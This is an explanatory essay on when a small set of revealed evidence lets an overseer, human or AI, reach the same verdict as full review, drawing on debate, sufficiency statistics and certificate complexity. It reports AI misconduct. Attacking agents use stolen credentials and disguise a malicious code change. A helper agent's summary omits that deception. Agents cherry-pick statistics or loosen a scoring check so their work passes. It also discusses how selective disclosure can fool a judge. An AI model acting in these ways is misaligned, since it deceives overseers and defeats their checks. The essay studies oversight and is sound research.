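# When a Few Revealed Features Are Enough for an Overseer to Judge Correctly

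## What is an overseer asking when only part of the evidence can be seen?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it did or concluded and deciding whether to accept the result. The overseer may be a person or another program, and usually sees much less than the system did. A coding agent (a language model that works on a computer by itself) can take thousands of steps in one run, and its user has perhaps an hour to review them, so someone or something has to select a part. An explanation can do this by highlighting a few lines. In a debate, two AI systems with opposite interests each point to the passages that favour their side. The question is when the selected part leads the overseer to the same decision as the whole would.

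A case consists of *features*, pieces that can be revealed separately, such as the pixels of an image, the entries of a table or the sentences of a document. The *judge* is the overseer who decides from the revealed features, and the judge's *budget* is the number of features or bits the judge can take in. An *explainer* is a single party who sees every feature and chooses which to reveal. *Debaters* are two opposed parties who both see every feature and take turns choosing which to reveal. The judge succeeds by reaching the *full-information verdict*, the decision the same judge would make after seeing and correctly weighing every feature.

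That standard is modest, since a borrower with a spotless file can still default. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on when explanations help people who decide with AI advice, points out that many real outcomes depend partly on chance that no visible feature records. A judge who reaches the full-information verdict from part of the file may still be wrong about the future, but reading the rest would not have changed the verdict.

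Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this setting mathematically. A world *w* is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value *f(w)* of some function of that list. Two debaters know the whole list. The judge knows only how likely each world is and can consider at most 2*N* features, *N* from each debater. The error is the distance between the winning answer and *f(w)*. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly measures how much oversight a debate requires by the number of queries the judge makes to its transcript. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts how researchers tested the arrangement, first with debaters who revealed parts of an image and later with debaters who quoted from a text hidden from the judge.

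### Records too long to read

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a security test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people tried to work out what the agents had done and why. METR evaluates AI systems independently of their developers. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and access to about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A million tokens takes about fifty hours to read.

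So the investigators handed most of the reading to other AI agents, which searched the transcripts and picked out a small number of snippets for people to inspect. These helpers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-sounding description. The helper that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, but METR caught the omission. METR noticed no outright lies by its helpers but could not rule out that they had deliberately given a misleading account. It also thinks an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time without them.

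The same difficulty arises in peaceful work. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write the paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. Reviewers' time cannot grow to match such volumes, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that AI summaries risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their software therefore links every label it puts on the agent's behaviour to the part of the transcript it describes.

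*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading only the final product, and not the log, does not reliably catch agents' errors. In an example from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an agent doing social science could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. The finished paper might look just like an honest one. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give a case from software in which an agent replaces a scoring rule that demands an exact match with one that accepts similar answers. The program still runs, but the score now means something else. One line in the record would show the overseer what happened, but only if the overseer knew which line to read.

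### Five checks on a loan

A much smaller case has the same structure and allows exact calculation. A loan application goes through five yes-or-no checks. The applicant passes each check with probability one half, independently of the others, and the lender should approve the loan if the applicant passes at least three. Of the 32 equally likely patterns of results, 16 call for approval. A judge who sees all five results can count the passes, while one who can see only some of them has to estimate whether the loan should be approved.

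The estimate follows from Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability the judge gives a possibility before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. To calculate the posterior, the judge multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence if the possibility is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the judge looks at the first two checks and sees two passes. The prior for "this loan deserves approval" is 1/2. Of the 16 patterns that deserve approval, 7 begin with two passes, so the probability of the evidence is 7/16 if the loan deserves approval. Its overall probability is 1/4. The posterior is therefore (1/2 × 7/16) ÷ 1/4, which is 7/8.

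| What the judge has seen | Probability that the loan deserves approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| One pass | 11/16 |
| Two passes | 7/8 |
| Two passes and one failure | 3/4 |
| Three passes | 1 |

These figures are right only if the results of the checks did not influence which ones the judge saw. That is true when the judge opens files at random, but usually not when the judge relies on an interested party. A judge may ignore this difference, as Kovařík and Carey's does, and update on each revealed feature without allowing for strategic selection.

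### Existence, disclosure and recognition

"Was the evidence enough?" can be three different questions. The first is whether a small *sufficient subset* exists, that is, a few features that fix the verdict whatever the hidden features are. The second is whether the party who chooses what to reveal will reveal such a subset. The third is whether the judge, on seeing it, can recognise what it establishes. The loan example shows that any of the three can fail without a fault in the other two.

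Whether a sufficient subset exists depends on the budget. With a budget of two checks, none does, because even if both results agree, the other three may all go the other way. Even if the explainer is perfectly honest and the judge perfectly competent, the two revealed results leave at least a one-in-eight chance of error, unless the explainer and judge have agreed on a code in which the choice of checks gives away the answer. A budget of three is enough, because at least three of the five results must agree, and those three determine the outcome.

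Something similar seems to hold for many questions about agents' logs. For one of their tests, Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. For each session, they recorded the decision that the user should have checked and the smallest set of passages sufficient to show it. After two rounds of review, human reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100. The sample favours small subsets because it includes only sessions in which a user had noticed something to object to. Asking whether the agent did anything wrong at all is a different kind of question. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of audits that use condensed records of agents' runs, notes that finding no violation in such a record does not prove that the agent complied.

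Disclosure fails when the explainer and the judge have different aims. Suppose three of five results can be revealed, and an applicant passes the first two checks and fails the rest. The full-information verdict is rejection, and revealing the three failures would prove it. But a broker who earns a commission only on approved loans chooses to reveal the two passes and one failure. A judge who ignores how these results were selected estimates a 3/4 chance that the applicant should be approved, and approves. This happens even though every revealed result is true and one is unfavourable. If the judge approves anything above even odds, the broker can win approval whenever the applicant has exactly two passes. That is the case in 10 of the 32 possible patterns, out of 16 that should be rejected.

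The judge must also recognize what the revealed evidence shows. Suppose that an honest explainer reveals the three failed checks as they appear in the file: a debt ratio, a number of late payments, and a length of employment. These figures prove that the application should be rejected, but the judge does not know the lender's limits, mistakes two of them for passes, and approves it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem in user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who looked through the usual display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Across the paper's three studies, a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions let participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. METR's investigators had similar trouble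 because the snippets they received were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

Psychologists who study groups made a similar division long before anyone applied it to AI. Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when a group member who has the right answer can convince the others. The group needs a shared language or mathematics and enough information for a solution. The member with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. The broker lacks the motivation. A rival who wants the loan refused might make up for that by revealing the failures that the broker left in the file, but this won't help much if the judge cannot tell a pass from a failure.

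### Explaining an output and establishing a truth

It also matters what a set of features is sufficient for. The features can be sufficient for a model's output, meaning the model would give the same output whatever the rest of the case looked like, or they can be sufficient to establish the truth about the case. People who ask for an explanation often want to know what establishes the truth but are told what determines the model's output.

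Suppose the lender uses a model that follows the majority of the first three checks and ignores the rest. Its output matches the real rule in 26 of the 32 patterns. An applicant passes checks one and two and fails the other three. The model approves the loan, and the explanation "because checks one and two were passes" is correct, since nothing else in the file could have changed the output, but the loan should be refused.

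Pixels that are enough for an image classifier can be nearly useless to a human judge. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes and searched each photograph for the pixels that mattered most to the network's confidence. They kept 5% of the pixels and blanked out the rest. One network that had been right on 95.2% of the whole test photographs was right on 94.8% of the remnants. Four people who looked at such remnants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people on whole photographs and 10% for blind guessing. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, got only 25.8% of the first network's remnants right.

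Still, the remnants carry real regularities of that collection of images. When Carter and colleagues trained fresh networks on the remnants alone, these networks did about as well on new remnants as ordinary networks do on whole photographs. But the regularities may have little to do with the object named in the label. In a photograph labelled "pizza", from a larger collection, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues also mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in medical photographs, which were there because a dermatologist already suspected cancer. The presence of a ruler may fully explain why the classifier raised the alarm, but a doctor learns almost nothing new about the patient's skin from it.

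In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a better model and a more exact explanation could not close the gap, at least where scientists want to learn how some part of nature works. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the model. Neither compares the workings of the model with the workings of the world, so perfecting both would still not show whether the two match. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model's prediction is evidence about the world. But that evidence comes from the model's record, and the lender in the example could know without any explanation that the model is right 26 times in 32.

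Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation helps a person judge a single case to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They tabulate 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system and its explanations. In 21 of them, the person and system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three, the combination did better than either alone, but it also did so when the person saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. The combination also did better than either alone in the remaining five, which were the only tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

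In their examples, whether the visible evidence is enough depends on the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace settles where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise from the opening of a film review does not settle whether the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A line drawn from a maze's entrance to its exit proves that the maze has a way out to anyone who can follow the line. This holds even if the system found the route by a very different process, though the line is then a poor explanation of the system. A line that runs through a wall does not settle whether there is a way out, since there may be another route.

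## What makes a subset of features sufficient?

The word "sufficient" comes from statistics, where Ronald Fisher introduced it in a 1922 paper. According to *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015), a commentary on that paper, Fisher wanted to reduce a body of data to a few quantities that keep all the relevant information and leave out the rest. A *statistic* is any quantity calculated from data, such as an average. It is sufficient for some unknown quantity if a person who knows the statistic would learn nothing more about the unknown from the full data. For example, Fisher showed that the average of the squared distances from the mean contained "the whole of the information" about the spread of a bell-shaped distribution. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed that averaging the absolute distances was the best way to estimate that spread.

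Suppose an auditor wants to know *p*, the share of all applicants who pass a certain check, and has the results of five applicants. A particular list of results with *k* passes has probability *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*). The list enters this formula only through *k*, so two lists with the same number of passes support the same conclusions about *p*, whatever their order. The factorisation theorem turns this into a general test. A statistic *T(x)* is sufficient for an unknown *θ* exactly when the probability of the data *x* equals a product

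*h(x)* × *g(T(x), θ)*

in which *h* does not depend on *θ*, and *g* depends on the data only through *T(x)*. In the auditor's example *T* is the number of passes and *h* is simply 1.

This does little to help a judge with a small budget, because the number of passes is not one of the features. Someone has to read all five results to count the passes, and the judge then has to trust the count. Occasionally a sufficient statistic is a single data point. If numbers are drawn at random between 0 and an unknown maximum *θ*, with every value equally likely, the largest number in the sample is sufficient for *θ*. But the judge must know that it is the largest, because a number picked at random from a hundred supports a much weaker conclusion about *θ* than the same number known to be the highest of the hundred.

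### From every case to one case

A similar condition applies to subsets of features. Let *Y* be the answer, *S* the revealed features and *H* the hidden ones. The revealed features are sufficient if, whatever values the features take,

P(*Y* | *S*, *H*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Once the judge knows *S*, learning *H* would not change the probability of any answer.

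This condition is demanding for the lender who should approve anyone with at least three passes out of five checks. No fixed list of four checks meets it, because some applicants pass two of the four and fail the other two, so the fifth check decides. A single list that works for every applicant must therefore include all five. For any one applicant, three matching results are enough, but which three match varies between applicants, so the lender can stop at three only if somebody who has seen the whole file picks them.

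*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls a subset that is sufficient for every input a global sufficient reason, and one that is sufficient for a single input a local sufficient reason. On the strict definition, a global sufficient reason must include every feature that ever affects the output, which may well be all of them. An overseer judging one case needs only a local sufficient reason.

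Fisher's definition is stricter than an overseer needs in another way too. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information about the unknown, so it can be used for any later decision about it. Three passes are enough to approve the applicant, but not for every later decision. The applicant may have three, four or five passes in total, and a lender who sets the interest rate by that number would have to keep reading.

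### Sufficient reasons

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) defines sufficiency for one case and one decision. The *completions* of the revealed features are all the full cases that agree with them. The revealed features are a *sufficient reason* if every completion gets the same verdict as the actual case. Complexity theorists call this a certificate. In the loan example, the three passes are a sufficient subset in this sense. Each of the two remaining checks can go either way, so there are four completions, and the lender approves all four.

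This definition doesn't involve probability, so it holds regardless of how applicants are distributed or who chose the three checks. A broker paid by commission can win approval by revealing three passes, but only for applicants who deserve it. Subercaseaux and colleagues apply the definition to a classifier's output. For oversight, that output must be replaced with the verdict the judge would reach with full information.

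A sufficient reason can be larger than necessary even when no feature can be removed from it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who passes separate checks on income, savings and debt. For an applicant with all four, the three checks are a sufficient reason, and dropping any one of them would mean approval was no longer guaranteed. But the guarantor alone would also have been enough. Researchers call the three checks a *minimal* sufficient reason and the guarantor a *minimum* one. A judge who can see only a few features wants a minimum reason, which is often much harder to find than a minimal one.

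### Nearly sufficient subsets

Even the smallest sufficient subset may be too large to read. Citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work, Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that more than nine features are probably too many for a person. The usual response is to give up certainty. A subset is *delta-sufficient* if a random completion gets the same verdict as the actual case with probability at least delta. In the simplest version, all completions are equally likely, so the probability is the fraction of completions that get the same verdict.

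| Revealed checks | Completions | Completions the lender approves | Delta for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 16 | 11 | 0.6875 |
| Two passes | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| Three passes | 4 | 4 | 1 |

These are the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gave for unselected checks. But delta is measured against the correct verdict in the actual case, which the judge does not know. If the applicant passes at least one of the three hidden checks, the correct verdict is approval, and the two revealed passes are 0.875-sufficient for it. If the applicant fails all three, the correct verdict is rejection, and the same two passes are only 0.125-sufficient for it. The judge sees the same two passes in both cases, so the judge can rely on a high delta only if the person who reports it knows the correct verdict and is honest about it.

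The choice of features can matter more than their number. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a scoring rule with five yes-or-no features, weighted 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1. The verdict is positive if the weights of the features present total at least 5. In their example, the first, fourth and fifth features are present, so the total is 6 and the verdict is positive. If a judge learns only that the first feature is present and the third absent, filling in the other three at random gives a positive verdict with probability 7/8. If the judge learns only that the second is absent and the fifth present, the probability is 1/8. Both pairs are true and equally long, but the second would leave an unsuspecting judge fairly confident of the wrong verdict. Adding the fourth feature to the first pair makes it fully sufficient, because the verdict is then positive whatever the other two features are.

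Accepting near-certainty instead of certainty can make a sufficient subset much smaller. In another of their examples, a rule has 1,000 features, the first with a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 with a weight of 1 each. The verdict is positive if the total reaches 1,250, and in this case every feature is present. The smallest fully sufficient subset has 251 features. It must include the first, because the other 999 cannot reach 1,250 by themselves, and any 250 of the rest to supply the remaining 250 points.

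If only the first feature is revealed, and each of the others is present or absent with equal probability, about 500 of the others will be present on average, twice as many as the verdict requires. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that this single feature is 0.999999-sufficient, but the inequality they use gives a much stronger result. It is a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average, and it puts the chance that too few features are present for the verdict below one in 10^54.

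A probabilistic guarantee may be enough for a bank customer who asks why an application failed. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine giving the customer a 0.95-sufficient reason, a short profile for which 95% of matching applicants would also be rejected. They doubt the customer would mind if the true figure were 94.9997%. An overseer looking for rare misconduct is in a different position, because the rare completions are the ones that matter.

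A program might do harm only when twenty particular switches in its settings are all on. If each switch is on or off at random, that happens once in 1,048,576 times. When the program is harmless, revealing nothing is therefore 0.999999-sufficient for the verdict "harmless". But someone who knows about the switches can turn them all on, and the probability calculated from random settings doesn't measure how likely that person is to do so. A fully sufficient reason must reveal at least one switch that is off. One is enough, and a judge who sees it doesn't need to consider probabilities.

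### How the hidden features are filled in

Delta also changes with the assumptions about the hidden features, even when the applicant, the rule and the revealed results stay the same. In the loan example, each applicant passes each check half the time. If applicants pass each check 80% of the time, two passes are 0.992-sufficient for approval, because only an applicant who fails all three remaining checks should be refused. If they pass 20% of the time, delta is 0.488.

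The effect is larger with many features. Suppose that in the 1,000-feature rule each minor feature is present in only a fifth of cases. On average about 200 will be present, and the chance that at least 250 are present is below one in a thousand. The feature that was 0.999999-sufficient for a positive verdict is now less than 0.001-sufficient, while the 251-feature subset remains fully sufficient.

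Dependence between features also affects sufficiency. Suppose half of all applicants are sound and pass each check nine times in ten, while the other half are shaky and pass one time in ten. Each check still has an overall pass rate of one half. But two passes are strong evidence that the applicant is sound, so they are 0.99-sufficient for approval instead of 0.875. An explainer who assumes independence would underestimate this even with the correct pass rate for every check.

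Researchers therefore have to state which distribution they use. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three common choices: any distribution, which they allow when proving general properties; a distribution in which the features are independent; and completions drawn from a fixed collection of real cases. Real cases preserve the dependence between features, but as more features are revealed, too few cases match them. Suppose a lender's archive holds only two files in which the applicant passed checks one and two, and the lender should have approved both. Those two passes then count as fully sufficient relative to the archive, even though another applicant could pass the same two checks and fail the other three.

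Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, build this dependence into their definition. They study classifiers that recognise objects from clouds of points in space, as a self-driving car might. Their program divides an object into regions, keeps some of them and replaces the rest with random patches from a bank of realistic ones. It runs the classifier on batches of these hybrids until it can tell statistically whether the answer stays the same often enough to meet a threshold. Xing and Lagniez limit the resulting guarantee to the particular object, division into regions, replacement method and threshold. They also warn that if the replacement patches look implausible, the test may measure how the classifier reacts to odd shapes instead of how it performs without the original regions.

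The obvious source of completions for an overseer of AI agents is the records of past runs. If misconduct is rare in those records, almost any handful of harmless lines will be delta-sufficient for "nothing wrong", with a delta close to 1. Delta is this high mostly because past misconduct was rare, and the lines the overseer read contribute very little to it.

### When one more feature changes the verdict

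A subset is *stable* if revealing more features of the same case would not change the verdict. Stability depends only on the hidden features' actual values, whereas sufficiency depends on all the values they could have had. For example, suppose an applicant passes all five checks and the judge approves whenever approval is more likely than not. The judge approves after seeing one pass, and revealing the other results would not change that verdict. That single pass is therefore stable, even though it is only 0.6875-sufficient.

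A fully sufficient subset is always stable for a judge who reasons correctly, because no completion could change the verdict. This guarantee does not hold when delta is below 1. For example, an applicant who passes checks one, two and five and fails three and four deserves approval. Revealing the first two checks gives a probability of 0.875 for approval. Although the next two results are also true, adding the third lowers the probability to 0.75 and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.5, at which point the judge no longer approves. The judge returns to the right verdict only when the fifth check is revealed.

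Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an even smaller example with three yes-or-no features. The example's probabilities imply that the answer is "yes" unless exactly two features are present. In the actual case, all three are present. With nothing revealed, five of the eight possible cases give "yes", a probability of 5/8. Revealing any one feature lowers it to 1/2, revealing any two leaves it there, and revealing all three raises it to 1. The empty set and the full set are therefore 5/8-sufficient, but no set in between is. This means that deleting features one at a time until no single deletion is possible may not find a minimal subset, although it does when delta is 1.

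When the judge learns one more feature, the chance of error can grow by at most a factor of one over the probability of what the judge learned. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If every hidden feature is a fair coin toss, each new one can at most double the chance of error, as happens in the loan example, where it rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2. Starting from a 0.999999-sufficient subset, the judge could then learn at least 18 more features before the chance of error reached 1/2. But a feature whose observed value had only a one-in-a-million chance can overturn the judgment by itself. A log line showing an agent using stolen credentials is presumably that kind of feature.

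Averaging over all cases removes this problem. Bassan and colleagues take the delta of a fixed set of features in each possible case, average the results, and prove that this average never falls when the set grows. The averages for the loan are as follows.

| Checks the lender always reads | Average delta |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| One | 0.570 |
| Two | 0.641 |
| Three | 0.719 |
| Four | 0.813 |
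| Five | 1.000 |

If the revealed features give approval a probability *q*, then approval is correct in a share *q* of the matching cases and has a delta of *q* there, while rejection is correct in the rest and has a delta of 1 − *q*. The average delta is therefore *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is smallest when *q* is one half. Revealing another feature splits *q* into a higher and a lower value that average out to *q*. Because the curve bends upwards, the split can only raise the average delta or leave it unchanged. An overseer who reads the same fields in every file can therefore add fields to the list without lowering the average delta, although the next field may still mislead in a single file.

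Image classifiers show the same behaviour. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give the example of a goldfish. They used SHAP, a method that scores each part of an input by its importance to the output, and kept the top quarter of the image with the rest blanked out. The classifier still answered "goldfish". When they restored one more square patch of the original photograph, the answer became "axolotl". (Whether the scores themselves shift when the photograph changes slightly is a separate problem.)

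### A guarantee from smoothing

Checking stability directly is infeasible for a network of any substantial size. Xue and colleagues divide each photograph into 64 patches. If an explanation shows 16 of them, there are 2^48 (about 280 trillion) ways to choose which of the other 48 to add. They therefore prove weaker properties. An explanation is *incrementally stable* with radius *r* if adding up to *r* patches leaves the answer unchanged. It is *decrementally stable* with radius *r* if removing up to *r* patches outside the explanation from the whole photograph also leaves the answer unchanged.

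Their method changes the classifier. Before each run, it keeps each visible patch with probability *λ* and blanks it otherwise, and it averages the classifier's output over many such runs. Adding one patch to the input can then change the averaged probability of any class by at most *λ*, because in all the other runs the new patch gets blanked and has no effect. With *r* new patches, the leading class can lose at most *rλ* and the runner-up can gain at most *rλ*. The answer is therefore safe up to a radius of

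*r* = (probability of the leading class − probability of the runner-up) ÷ 2*λ*.

If the leading class has 0.9, the runner-up has 0.1 and *λ* is 1/8, this gives 3.2, so adding three more patches cannot change the answer, whichever three are chosen. Xue and colleagues can calculate the average exactly from 64 runs by using suitably correlated masks, so there is no sampling error.

The certified radii are small. The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2*λ*), which is one patch at *λ* = 1/2, two at 1/4 and four at 1/8. To cover all 2^48 additions, the incremental and decremental radii would each have to reach 24, half of the hidden patches, which would require a *λ* of at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive, on average, at most a third of one patch from the 16 in the explanation, which would probably be too little for a confident prediction.

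Smoothing also reduces accuracy. In tests on 2,000 images, accuracy fell as *λ* fell, most sharply for ResNet50, an older type of image network, and less for a Vision Transformer, which tolerates missing patches better. The certified radii, however, seem to be much smaller than the true ones. Xue and colleagues searched 250 images for additions or removals that would change the answer, and the explanations often held up until the changes covered as much as half of the image. The search may have missed some, so the true radius probably lies between the certified radius and the one the search found.

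### A rate from sampling

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, a later paper by Jin, Xue, Wong and colleagues (2025), replaces the worst case with a frequency. It defines the *stability rate* at radius *r* as the share of all possible additions of up to *r* features that leave the answer unchanged. A rate of 1 is the same as incremental stability. Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by running the classifier on randomly drawn additions and counting how often the answer stays the same. With 150 draws, the estimate lies within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, however many features there are. The method works on any classifier without changing it.

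Their main tests used 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. Each photograph was divided into 196 patches, and the explanation showed the top quarter. For one photograph of a sea turtle, revealing three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef". The sampled stability rates remained informative when many patches were added, where the smoothing certificates no longer guaranteed anything. The rates also separated good explanation methods from bad ones. On images, SHAP and the similar method LIME gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than a random choice of patches. On text, the differences were less clear. Mild smoothing, with *λ* at 1/2 or above, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

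Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial". Their photographs have 49 patches shown and 147 hidden, which gives 529,544 ways to add three or fewer hidden patches. Suppose one particular hidden patch always changes the answer when added. Only 2% of these additions include it, so the stability rate is still 0.98, and about one test in twenty would miss it in all 150 draws. Even 150 unchanged answers out of 150 would be compatible, at 90% confidence, with about 8,000 additions that change the answer, and an opponent who knows the hidden patches needs only one of them.

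Both methods also need a judge who can look at hundreds of versions of the same case without remembering the earlier ones. A classifier can do this, and so can a language model that starts fresh each time, but a human overseer who has seen the decisive line cannot go back to judging the case without it.

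## Which questions have small sufficient subsets, and how hard are they to find?

*Certificate complexity* measures how many features are enough for a judge to settle a question. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) defines it for a function *f* that turns *n* yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer. For a single case *x*, *C(f, x)* is the size of the smallest sufficient subset, or certificate. The certificate complexity *C(f)* is the largest value of *C(f, x)* over all cases. *C*₁ is the largest value over cases where the answer is yes, and *C*₀ is the largest over cases where it is no.

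Four simple functions show how the size of a sufficient subset can vary. OR gives yes if at least one feature is present. "Did the agent ever use stolen credentials?" is an OR over the lines of a log. One line can prove yes, but proving no requires reading every line, because any unread line might record such a use. AND gives yes only if every feature is present, as in "Did all the tests pass?", and one failed test proves no. Majority gives yes if more than half of the features are present. Parity gives yes if the number of features present is odd. Changing any one feature changes the parity, so a judge who has read all but one feature still knows nothing about the answer if the last is equally likely to be present or absent.

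| Question about *n* features | Features needed to prove yes | Features needed to prove no |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | *n* |
| AND | *n* | 1 |
| Majority (*n* odd) | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 |
| Parity | *n* | *n* |

The same budget can therefore be enough to establish one answer to a question but far too small to establish the other. With a budget of one line from a 10,000-line log, an overseer can learn that an agent broke a rule but not that it broke none. Asking "Did the agent follow every rule?" instead doesn't help, because it only swaps which answer is "yes" and which is "no".

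*On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (Dahiya and Mahajan, 2022) gives the sizes of the smallest sufficient subsets for any threshold rule. If the answer is yes when at least *k* of *n* features are present, proving yes takes *k* features and proving no takes *n* − *k* + 1. The two sizes always add up to *n* + 1. If a lender raises the bar from three passes out of five to four, proving that an approval is correct takes four checks instead of three, while proving that a refusal is correct takes two instead of three.

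Majority questions need far fewer features if near-certainty is enough. Suppose there are 101 features, each a fair coin toss, and the answer is yes. An overseer must see 51 present features to be certain, but 16 are already about 0.96-sufficient. With parity, even 100 of the 101 features are only 0.5-sufficient.

Parity may look artificial, but it can arise from the way a log records events. Suppose each line records whether the agent pressed a switch that turns monitoring on or off. Whether monitoring is on at the end depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even, so every line matters. If each line recorded the switch's position instead, the last line would settle the question. (Claims about whole blocks of lines can also get around the problem, if the judge has a way to check them.)

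### How much a good selector saves

*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function called Tribes, which combines AND with OR. An example is a safety review with ten requirements, each of which is met if any one of its ten documents is adequate, so there are 100 documents, or features, in total. An explainer can prove that the system passes by revealing one adequate document for each requirement, or that it fails by revealing all ten inadequate documents for one requirement. Either proof takes only ten features, but a judge without an explainer may have to open all 100.

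The saving can't be larger than this for certificates of size ten. Every yes-certificate contradicts every no-certificate on some feature, because otherwise a single case could contain both. An unaided judge can therefore work in rounds, each time picking any possible yes-certificate that fits the features read so far and reading the rest of it. If the case matches the certificate, the answer is yes. If not, the judge has read at least one new feature of every no-certificate that was still possible. The judge knows the answer after at most *C*₀ rounds of at most *C*₁ features each, so an unaided judge never needs more than *C*₀ × *C*₁ features, which is 100 in the safety review.

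If both answers have equally small certificates, an informed selector can at best reduce the number of features the overseer must read to about the square root of what it would otherwise be. For majority, the selector saves only about half the reading, and for parity it saves none.

### Substitutes and complements

Certificate sizes don't depend on how likely each case is. A judge who will settle for a good estimate also needs to know how much each feature adds to the others. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, start from the value of a piece of information to someone who has to make a decision. If *u(d, e)* is the benefit of decision *d* when the truth is *e*, the value of a signal *A* is

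*V(A)* = E[ max over *d* of E[*u(d, e)* | *A*] ],

the average benefit when the person sees *A* first and then makes the best decision. Two signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less once the person has the other, so that *V(A, B)* − *V(B)* ≤ *V(A)* − *V*(nothing). They are *complements* if the inequality runs the other way. In Chen and Waggoner's example, a commuter wonders whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number shows that by itself.

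The loan checks can be either, depending on the question. Suppose the judge gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the error is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). The first two columns of errors below assume each check is an independent fair coin toss. The third uses the previous section's even mix of sound and shaky applicants.

| Checks read | Is the number of passes odd? | Are there at least three passes? | Is the applicant sound? |
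|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

When the question is whether the applicant is sound, the first check removes almost two thirds of the error, and each later check removes less than the one before. When the question is whether there are at least three passes, the last check removes the most error. Parity is the extreme case of complements, because only the last check removes any error, regardless of the order in which the checks are revealed.

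The middle column illustrates a general result. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that if features are independent, the average delta of a fixed set is *supermodular*: adding a feature to a set raises the average by at least as much as adding it to any of that set's subsets. Average delta is 1 minus twice the error in the table, so independent features are never strict substitutes under this measure. Features become substitutes when they have a common cause, such as the applicant's soundness. Chen and Waggoner also looked for signals that are substitutes for every possible decision, with largely negative results.

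Selection is easier when the signals are substitutes. If a judge can see *k* of them, Chen and Waggoner show that an efficient algorithm can find a set worth at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible. When the signals are complements, an algorithm must test exponentially many sets to guarantee any positive fraction of the best value, even if the signals are independent fair bits. This limit is on the number of tests and doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. For example, suppose the answer is the parity of ten features hidden among twenty, and the judge can see ten. Only one of the 184,756 possible sets has any value, and testing any other set rules out only that set.

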